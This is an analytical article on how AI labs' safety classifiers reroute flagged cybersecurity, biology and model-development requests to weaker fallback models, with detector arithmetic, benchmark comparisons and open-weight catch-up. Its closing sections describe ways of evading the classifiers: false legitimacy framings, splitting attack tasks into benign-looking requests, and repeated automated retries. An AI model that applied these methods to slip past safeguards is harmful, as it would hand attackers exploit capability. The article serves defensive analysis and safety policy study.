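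Anthropic published no miss rate for the new classifier, and readers can't calculate one from the 85% figure. In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce the 40,095 flags to about 6,000. If the detector caught 50 attackers instead of 99, the total would fall by only 49 flags, about 0.1% of the original number. A company could therefore report the same 85% whether its detector had become more accurate or had started to miss half the attackers.

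Even the company has difficulty measuring misses in live traffic. At the low threshold in the example, one malicious session is among the 959,905 that the detector did not flag. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Companies therefore test their classifiers on known harmful requests, which show how well the classifiers handle attacks that someone has already thought of.

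### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic changed both what it tried to block and how accurately it blocked it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is distributed. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so searching compiled programs is more often a sign of an attack. Some defenders also have good reasons to search compiled programs, and Anthropic accepts that it will flag them.

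Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin because the new model, Fable 5.1, is better at hacking, but it expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. According to MacRumors (2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer in cybersecurity. To check this kind of improvement, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. The rate in practice could be different because Fable users may bring harder problems than Opus users do.

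The same document also reports a test for missed requests, in which Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples covering the prohibited and high-risk classes. That is better evidence than a fall in fallbacks, but a classifier with a perfect score could still miss some harmful requests. One that misses 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of flagging every example in a test of 300.

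Version 5.2 reduced blocks again in November, by 55% overall from version 5.1, according to Pogorelec, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks on 5.1 were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The 55% fall can't be combined with the 60% improvement expected from version 5.1, because the earlier figure referred to false positives in one product, while the newer figures count all blocks across three.

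Biology was the most heavily restricted field in June, but by September it was among those where Anthropic reported its lowest false-positive rates. To make coordinated attacks more expensive, Anthropic now charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before an answer begins, so a biologist may have to pay for a request that was wrongly flagged. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that point. Users who use Fable, including version 5.2, for routine security work should still expect high fallback rates, according to Anthropic's help page.

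## What happens when the detector fires

What happens after the detector fires depends on whether the user reached Fable through one of Anthropic's own apps or through other software that uses Anthropic's programming interface, the Messages API.

### In Anthropic's apps

After the Claude app passes the consultant's request to Opus 4.8 and shows the notice, it leaves Opus selected for the rest of the conversation. If the consultant next asks how to lay out the client's report, Opus answers that too, although Fable could have done it.

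The consultant can select Fable again at any time, but the original request can trigger the classifiers again as long as it stays in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to edit that message before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword it for Fable or send it to a weaker model.

If Opus's own safety checks also stop the request, the app doesn't try a third model, and the user has to edit the message or apply for trusted access.

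These rules apply on the web, in the phone and desktop apps, and in Claude Code. Fable 5's system card (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions some unnamed interfaces that always fall back to Opus. Customers cannot change this, and the interfaces log an event each time they switch.

### In software built on Fable

When the classifiers block an API request and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the developer's software receives only a reply marked as a refusal. Anthropic uses the same label when the model declines, but it usually adds a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, when the classifiers block a request. The server reports the request as successful, so a developer who monitors only errors won't notice that customers are getting empty replies. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, recommends counting these blocks separately.

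A developer who wants fallback can let Anthropic choose the second model for each category, or list up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic restricts which models can appear on the list. Developers can also write their own software to resend the request.

Developers have to enable the API's automatic fallback in every request, and it doesn't cover requests sent in bulk for later processing. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the block instead, so an application with many flagged requests could lose its fallback when demand is highest.

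The response names the model that wrote it, but only the developer is sure to see that name. Someone using a legal research tool built on Fable, for example, would know that Opus had answered only if the tool displayed it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when Opus wrote a streamed reply from the start, nothing in the stream marked the switch, so developers had to check the usage record. Anthropic has since added a marker.

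### In the middle of a long task

Suppose the consultant gives the whole job to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. Two hours in, a classifier flags a step. If Fable has not yet written anything in that step, Opus receives the same request, including the conversation so far. It doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning, because Opus models can't read it and the API removes it.

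Some software streams Fable's answer, receiving the text as Fable writes it. If the detector fires partway through a streamed answer, Opus continues from the text Fable has already written, but without Fable's reasoning or any unfinished tool call. If the answer isn't streamed, the API leaves out Fable's partial answer and Opus starts again.

With streaming, the user also keeps whatever Fable wrote before the flag, since fallback limits only what Fable does afterward. Where there is no fallback, Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial text, but by then developers have already received it.

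Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, though Anthropic warns developers that it may try Fable again sooner. Anthropic does this to avoid charging for attempts that the classifiers would predictably stop again. An API session can therefore return to the stronger model automatically, while a conversation in the apps stays on Opus until the user switches back.

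Many agents divide their work among subagents, which are separate model sessions that each handle part of the task. If the classifiers flag one subagent, only that one moves to Opus and the others stay on Fable, so the consultant's final report could contain work from both models. Bricken and colleagues describe the same behaviour in Claude Code. In an application built on the API, the developer has to request fallback for each subagent separately, or a flagged subagent will stop.

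If the classifiers stop Fable partway through an answer, the customer pays Fable's rates for the input and the text already written, then Opus's rates for its reply. Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before an answer begins if they involve biology, language-model development or attempts to extract reasoning. At launch, it didn't charge for any of these early blocks.

Switching models in a long conversation would also be expensive without a credit. Anthropic stores a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to process it all again at every step. Opus can't use Fable's cache and has to make its own. At launch prices, making a cache cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading an existing one cost a tenth of it. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens already cached for Fable, switching would have cost at least as much as 250,000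 ordinary input tokens without the credit, but cost the same as 20,000 with it. Anthropic still gives this credit on most models.

### Which model takes over

At launch, Anthropic rerouted Fable's flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8. The one exception was requests about language-model development, which Fable answered itself with its abilities secretly reduced. The table shows how the treatment of Fable's flagged requests has changed.

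| Flagged request | June 9, 2026 | After the June 11 revision | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Language-model development | Fable, secretly weakened | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Blocked |

Anthropic now chooses the fallback model by risk area. It considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries in biology, so it lets Opus 5 answer flagged biology questions. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8, so a consultant who chose Opus 5.5 to avoid Fable's classifiers would have flagged requests sent to the same fallback model. The drop in quality after a cybersecurity flag grows as Anthropic releases stronger models and keeps Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

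Anthropic has also extended the arrangement to its smaller models. Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. Haiku 5.5 has classifiers too, but developers have to set up any fallback in their own software.

Requests that try to extract a model's reasoning have no fallback because Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. Rerouting these requests from Fable to Opus 5 would achieve little, since Anthropic blocks them there too. Developers can trigger the block unintentionally, for example by asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers. Anthropic tells them to change the instruction and use the reasoning summaries it provides.

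### OpenAI tried rerouting and then moved away from it

When OpenAI decided whether to reroute a request from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, it judged the user as well as the request. By keeping a record of each account, it could identify a risky user whose requests looked harmless one at a time, but when it flagged a user by mistake, it also rerouted their unrelated work.

OpenAI tested the second stage of its detector, a model that sorts cybersecurity content by risk, on deliberately difficult examples. The model caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky.

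At first, OpenAI notified rerouted users only in a test version of Codex's command-line program. It promised to add notices to its other Codex products within days. Developers could also see which model had responded in their API logs. To get GPT-5.3-Codex back, individuals had to verify their identity through the trusted access programme, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team.

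OpenAI had stopped this automatic switching by mid-March, and wrote in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it no longer downgraded the model for cybersecurity use. It began to block individual high-risk messages from customers who were outside the trusted access programme and whose data it had agreed not to keep. For other customers, it continued to monitor use and act against malicious accounts. This division makes sense because OpenAI can't later investigate conversations it hasn't kept.

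With GPT-5.6, OpenAI brought the weaker model back as an option. If its systems find a request suspicious, the answer pauses for a further check and then either continues or disappears. During the pause, users may see an offer to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI said that users decide whether to switch and that this control would not silently switch models in Codex. A user with many recent risky requests could face the extra check on every request, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

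OpenAI offered the retry because the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model in the same family, had become much stricter. OpenAI said these safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes only the check and the possible block, so OpenAI may have withdrawn the retry or just shortened the page.

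GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can become more cautious without handing the request to another model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These users can still use the stronger model for other work, but this approach relies on the model's own refusals, which a jailbreak may overcome.

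In the API, OpenAI may suspend access to its more capable cybersecurity models for seven days. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a company can give each of its users an identifier, so that OpenAI can suspend one person instead of the whole organisation. Customers who can't wait seven days can appeal to OpenAI's support staff.

In OpenAI's descriptions of these later models, then, a weaker model answers only if the user asks for it.

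### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no sign it was working. It covered frontier language-model development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company wanted to enforce the ban against those most willing to break it.

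Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, quoted the original passage from the 319-page system card. For these requests, Anthropic would make Fable less effective instead of falling back to another model. It would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch guide for developers by Bricken and colleagues listed three kinds of block but not this fourth safeguard.

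Researchers began to object within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Some critics were AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

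Lambert objected to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on Interconnects, he called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that API users would receive a reason for each block. It revised the system card on June 11. The next day it suspended Fable because of the government order, so many users probably first saw the visible fallback in July.

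Willison's post *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be targeted more narrowly, which Anthropic said let the company release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

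A notice lets an attacker see at once whether an attempt has failed, while a hidden safeguard leaves them to infer it from the quality of the answer. A company that expects probing also needs a wider safety margin, which means more false alarms. Anthropic warned of more false alarms when it made the safeguard visible.

But the secrecy was weakest against the people it was meant to stop. Anthropic had announced the safeguard and listed the kinds of work it covered, so a well-funded competitor could read the system card and compare Fable's answers with another model's. This would take more effort than reading a notice, but a company able to train a frontier model has the resources to do it. A student or small start-up flagged by mistake would be much less likely to discover that they had been flagged.

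The harm to those users would also be worse than from an ordinary false alarm. Suppose an engineer asks Fable to improve some chip-design code and gets a deliberately poor answer without being told. They may spend days building on bad code, or conclude that an approach doesn't work when Fable was holding back. A visible fallback would let them use another model or report the mistake. Users can't report an error they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints it uses elsewhere to find false positives. Its claim that there would be very few false positives would also have been hard for anyone outside the company to check.

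If Anthropic had weakened the model covertly, users would also have doubted many answers that the safeguard hadn't changed. It would have affected only 0.03% of traffic, but anyone working near the restricted area who got a disappointing answer would have had reason to wonder whether the safeguard was responsible. The outside firm that traced July's complaints about Fable to the classifier might have found lower scores but no cause.

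Researchers who test models depend on this information too. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can retry a declined Claude request on another model and record which model produced each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. A tester can then separate Fable's results from Opus's. If Fable itself had answered with reduced ability, the record would not show it.

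Anthropic's safeguards in other areas also count against the hidden design. It used visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared catastrophic misuse, so it evidently thought they could be strong enough. By September, it listed language-model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. This supports its claim that a good visible classifier takes time to build, but apparently months at most. Anthropic could have delayed Fable, or launched it with a cruder visible filter and accepted more complaints. Either would have been better than deliberately weakening customers' answers without telling them.

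After the reversal, users would know about the restriction, but it remained in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the restriction did not serve its stated purpose, because Anthropic could still use its best model to build a better one. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that if the aim was to slow AI development, the leading company should stop using its top model for that work and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then, he said, by definition not advance.

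That holds only until someone else catches up. A competitor using Fable could overtake Anthropic and advance the frontier, perhaps with weaker safeguards, which was the outcome Anthropic said it feared. It is harder to answer Howard's other point, that a restriction on everyone except the company imposing it increases that company's advantage, whether or not users can see the restriction.

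## What an attacker can still get from the weaker model

Suppose a criminal, rather than the consultant, asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit. The classifier flags the request and Opus 4.8 replies. The criminal still has a capable model to work with, and if Opus refuses, they can try other companies' models. An attacker can therefore still do harm, but successful rerouting limits them to what they could do with the fallback model or the best other tool they can get, whichever is better.

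In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic concludes that the model gives no more help with cybersecurity tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That comparison doesn't measure how much Opus 4.8 helps a criminal. Anthropic also played down the bypass that Amazon researchers found by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models, which could reproduce their findings.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect detector

In an invented example, a strong model can complete 80% of the harmful tasks an attacker cares about. The fallback model can complete 30% and the best model from any other source 25%. The detector misses 5% of attempts. The attacker can complete 30% of the tasks whatever the detector does, because the company also sells the fallback model separately. If they make one attempt at each task, the strong model answers 5% of the time and the fallback model 95% of the time, so their expected success rate is

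0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30% = 32.5%.

Releasing the strong model has raised the attacker's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 50 if there were no detector. More generally, the increase is *e*(*s* − *b*), where *e* is the detector's miss rate, *s* the strong model's success rate and *b* the success rate of the attacker's best other option.

Blocking would do no better than rerouting in this example. An attacker who gets no answer from the strong model can use the fallback model directly and still complete 30% of the tasks. Blocking would do better if the company used the fallback model only for flagged requests and didn't sell it to the public, because rerouting would then give attackers something they couldn't otherwise get.

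The fixed 5% miss rate is the weakest part of the calculation. If the attacker can try each task many times, and each try independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the expected success rate rises to about 50% with 10 tries, 62% with 20 and 76% with 50. Real tries aren't independent. Sending the same words again will mostly get the same result, but an attacker who learns from each failure will improve, and one who finds a trick that works can reuse it on the next task, which may push the miss rate for that attacker close to 100%.

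An average success rate can hide this. Suppose one attacker in 20 has a universal jailbreak, the other 19 don't, and all of them make the same number of attempts. The detector still misses 5% of attempts, and the average success rate is still 32.5%. But the attacker with the jailbreak succeeds at the strong model's full rate of 80%, and if a single success could do enormous damage, that rate matters far more than the average.

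The calculation also assumes that one model does each whole task. In a long task, Fable may do the early steps before the detector fires and Opus takes over. Attackers can also combine models deliberately. Anthropic reports that in one outside firm's tests of Fable 5.1, the few working exploits all depended on a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help. Combining models would then add little to the 30%, but if Anthropic is wrong, attackers can score somewhat higher than either model alone.

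### How much weaker Opus 4.8 is

The Fable 5 system card compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic ran with its safeguards off. The Mythos scores therefore also apply to Fable with its classifiers fully bypassed.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description, on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model caused a memory error or worse | 80.0% | 61.5% |
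| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which it gained some control over what was written to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Milestones reached on the way to a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a known flaw, but much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. In the Firefox test, it often gained partial control of the program but completed an exploit in only 22 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos. How much an attacker gains by getting past the detector therefore depends heavily on the task. At the invented 5% miss rate, the detector's misses would add about 0.3 percentage points to an attacker's success rate on CyberGym and about 4 points on Firefox.

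These tests are easier than real attacks. ExploitBench supplies the official fix for each flaw, which reveals where the flaw is. The Firefox test supplies known crashes and leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would contain most exploits. The 8.8% figure therefore overstates the chance of breaking into someone's browser, but the risk isn't negligible, since an attacker may need only one working exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but an automated attacker still got it to complete 57% of a set of mostly simple attack tasks.

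Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that Fable with fallback would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in all its tests. That is sensible, but a direct measurement would also have captured any benefit Opus got from work Fable had already done.

A chart in the launch announcement shows Fable making no progress on a set of attack tasks, but it covers only Fable's own contribution. Anthropic ran the test in a mode that blocks flagged responses instead of sending them to Opus 4.8, so a criminal using the Claude app would also have had Opus's help. The test didn't include any attempts to evade the safeguards, so it shows only that the classifiers recognise undisguised attack work. The chart does suggest that whatever Fable did before the block helped little with those tasks.

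### OpenAI's 95% and 1.5%

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports a much wider gap, but on a different measure. It introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra security training. Only approved defenders can use it, through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI compared how often its models respond to requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login check or chaining several exploits together.

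| Model | Safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | System-level checks removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Restricted to approved users | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Restricted to approved users | 95.0% |

The figures measure how much OpenAI withholds from people who simply ask, not how well Sol's safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. A system could refuse 98.5% of plain requests and still fail against the first good jailbreak.

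These results also provide little evidence about OpenAI's detector. Removing the system-level checks raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's own trained refusals accounted for nearly all the withholding on these requests. Using the 1.5% as a detector's miss rate in the earlier formula would therefore be a mistake.

Sol also has the skill to do what it refuses to do. Without system-level checks, it performed better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns. It was also better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model's shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, and at judging how serious new flaws were. Someone who overcame Sol's refusals would therefore have a model roughly as capable as the one OpenAI reserves for approved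 users.

### Why Anthropic kept an old fallback model

The cybersecurity safeguard would soon have become pointless if Anthropic had kept rerouting flagged requests to its newest Opus model, as it did at launch. Opus 5, released on July 24, produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts on the Firefox test, about six times Opus 4.8's rate. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released on September 22, met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its system card. Mythos 5.1 had scored 98.0% on Firefox. Rerouting a hacker from Fable 5.1 to an unguarded Opus 5.5 would therefore not have reduced what they could do.

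Anthropic avoided this by keeping Opus 4.8 as the cybersecurity fallback. But anyone can also buy Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and only the classifiers on those models limit their users to Opus 4.8's level of cybersecurity capability. An attacker can therefore target whichever of Anthropic's strong models has the weakest protection. Anthropic considers the safeguards on Opus 5.5 about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If they are also similar in design, a jailbreak for one might work on the other.

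### When free models catch up

Anthropic can't control the attacker's other options. The most important are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor a private copy or close a user's account. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

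In July 2026, open-weight models were still well behind the most capable models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a new model from Moonshot AI just before the company published the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. It produced no full exploits for the 41 flaws, while the most capable models produced 20 on average. Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback model, had scored 40% in Anthropic's own runs. If the two sets of scores are roughly comparable, it was still better at writing exploits than any model an attacker could download.

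Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of this.

By December, Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that Mythos ran with its safeguards disabled and Kimi ran as released, at about $42 per successful run. One of the networks was Doing Life, which no model had completed when UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its June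 launch. Neither model completed the hardest network in the new tests.

For attacks on small networks, people can now download a model with roughly the ability that Fable 5's classifiers were blocking in June. The classifiers kept that ability from the general public for about five months, which is close to the usual lag. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since then.

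A delay of that length can be valuable if defenders use the stronger models during it to find and fix flaws. But because it is only a delay, rerouting has to be justified again with each new release. For network attacks like those in the tests, Fable 5.2's classifiers now keep from attackers only what Fable 5.2 can do beyond what Kimi K3.1 Pro can.

The invented example shows how the same detector, with its 5% miss rate, becomes less important as other models improve.

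| Situation | Strong model | Attacker's best other option | Expected success with one try | Added by the detector's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 32.5% | 2.5 points |
| Company upgrades the fallback model | 80% | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| An open-weight model catches up | 80% | 80% | 80% | None |
| Company releases a stronger model | 95% | 80% | 80.75% | 0.75 points |

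The attacker becomes more dangerous in every row, while the detector's misses account for less of the danger than at the start. A company could therefore truthfully report that jailbreaks of its model give attackers less uplift than before, even as attacks were becoming much easier.

AISI estimated that tasks both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6, an older closed model of similar ability. An attacker has little reason to jailbreak an expensive model instead of using a cheaper one with removable safeguards, unless the expensive model can do something the cheaper one can't.

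Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be a full replacement for an unguarded Mythos 5. It matched Mythos on simulated networks, but those have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The result also doesn't establish that Kimi can write browser exploits as well as Mythos can, a task Kimi K3 did badly on in July. Running the model privately also takes a lot of hardware. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so at one byte per parameter the weights alone would fill about 3 terabytes of memory. A well-funded group could rent the hardware, but a lone criminal would probably use a hosted copy, which the host could monitor.

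None of these results can be carried over to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity tests, and a half-year gap in hacking could be longer or shorter in virology.

### Can a model be weak in only one field?

An ideal fallback model would match Fable at everything except the restricted field, so a false alarm would make little difference to honest users and attackers would get little useful help. Opus 4.8 falls short of this because it is older and weaker in general, so a programmer whose harmless request is flagged gets worse help with their code.

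Opus 5 came closer to the ideal. Anthropic found that it equalled or beat Fable 5 on many general tests. Its weakness in hacking was narrow. On OSS-Fuzz, it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 4 programs, against 13 for Mythos 5, but it caused a memory error or worse in 79.4% of its trials, almost the same as Mythos's 80.0%. The ability to find flaws seems to come with being good at programming. That fits Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities from Opus 5 onwards, since blocking these searches on Fable would have done little to hinder an attacker who could use Opus.

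As models gain general ability, they apparently also get better at writing exploits, but later. Without any targeted training, Opus 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test, and Opus 5.5 closed the gap with Mythos within two months. A model that is strong everywhere else may be poor at hacking, but a company can't count on the next generation being poor at it too.

AsiaOne reported in October that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cybersecurity capabilities because of fears about AI-powered hacking. AISI then found the reduced model comparable to Mythos 5, the best closed model of June, at breaking into simulated company networks, and Faisal reports that it refused none of the tasks. The original might have been more dangerous, but only a comparison of the two versions would show how much capability Moonshot removed.

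In biology, the gap between Fable and its fallback model is less clear. At launch, when the fallback was still Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Opus 5, which now receives Fable's flagged biology questions, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 stronger in this field, based on other evidence.

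If that judgement is right, rerouting denies an attacker Mythos's advantage in long, open-ended research. If the automated tests are more accurate, an attacker loses very little when a request is rerouted from Fable to Opus 5. The main protection is then the narrower set of classifiers that Anthropic runs on Opus 5, which block questions about biological and chemical weapons rather than rerouting them.

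## Kinds of evasion and what each one tests in the defence

An attacker who wants more than the fallback model offers has to get a request past the detector. The wordings that work change as companies retrain their detectors, but the underlying weaknesses change more slowly. For example, no amount of training lets a detector check who is asking. Publicly known kinds of evasion can therefore be sorted by the property of the defence that each one tests.

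### What a claimed jailbreak may have defeated

To get dangerous help from Fable, an attacker needs the main model to comply, the classifier to miss the exchange, and the answer to be good enough to use. Someone who announces a jailbreak may have achieved only the first of these.

SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed that prompting methods involving several AI agents had extracted useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The hacker posted screenshots and an alleged copy of Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful assistance.

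Anthropic benefits from a strict definition, but parts of the claim wouldn't meet a looser one either. Fable's rerouting classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation, so an answer on that topic only had to get past the model's own refusals. A leaked system prompt doesn't help anyone break into a network, and Anthropic already publishes its system prompts. The claims about cybersecurity and chemistry are harder to dismiss, and an expert would have to read the full answers to settle them.

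Rerouting can also mislead testers, who could mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for a jailbreak of Fable if the software doesn't show which model replied. If several models work together, a model other than the one being tested may have supplied the dangerous part. In its bug bounty for Fable 5, Anthropic let participants use other models but required the tested model to do all the key intellectual work.

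In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at UK AISI, Davies gives a reason why public claims and system cards can both be accurate when they seem to conflict. Companies have put most of their effort into a narrow set of requests, such as those about biological weapons, and other harmful topics remain much easier to unlock. A model can therefore look robust in its system card while people on social media quickly get it to write something toxic.

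A model can respond without refusing and still not give a useful answer. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with a list of topics that a comprehensive answer would cover, and required it to address a minimum number of them. Their grading instructions also covered technical depth and concrete steps.

An answer can pass such a test and still give no uplift. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore uses tasks that weak models can't do, strong models with safeguards refuse, and a strong model without safeguards can complete. Anthropic chose easier tasks for red-teaming Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If testers failed, Anthropic could be fairly sure that the safeguards had stopped them, not a lack of ability. But success on these tasks shows only that the safeguards failed, since an attacker could probably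 have done the same work with an older model.

### Five kinds of evasion

For each kind of evasion, the table lists an honest user whose behaviour can look much the same to a detector. Countermeasures tend to harm these users the most.

| Kind of evasion | Property under strain | Honest user who looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful work presented as legitimate | The detector can't verify context | A consultant with a signed contract |
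| A task spread over many requests | The detector may judge each part alone | A programmer building software piece by piece |
| Unusual forms of text | The detector may have seen too few examples | Someone who mixes two languages |
| Long agent sessions | The evidence is scattered | A team that leaves an agent working overnight |
| Automated repetition | Each block gives the attacker feedback | A company whose software retries failed requests |

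### Harmful work presented as legitimate

A false story can work because the conversation doesn't contain the facts that would expose it, such as whether a system's owner agreed to a penetration test.

A false justification can get a harmful request past the main model even if the classifier still flags it. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's model without the production classifiers, reviewers found it somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. In cybersecurity, such a framing would get past the model's refusal, but the classifier would still assess the task itself.

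Anthropic's main countermeasure is to flag risky work, with a wide safety margin, regardless of who asks for it. A consultant with a real contract is therefore treated the same as a criminal who invents one. Anthropic also checks identity and purpose outside the conversation, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Honest users who need the stronger model have to apply for access, and a student or hobbyist may have no employer or contract to cite.

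### A task spread over many requests

A classifier that is given only one conversation can't account for what the same person asked in another. Even within one conversation, each request may be acceptable if the user doesn't state the purpose that connects them.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, split attack tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim, but these smaller requests never revealed the aim or the target. The classifier handled each of them correctly under Anthropic's rules, so retraining it to block them would have meant blocking ordinary defensive work.

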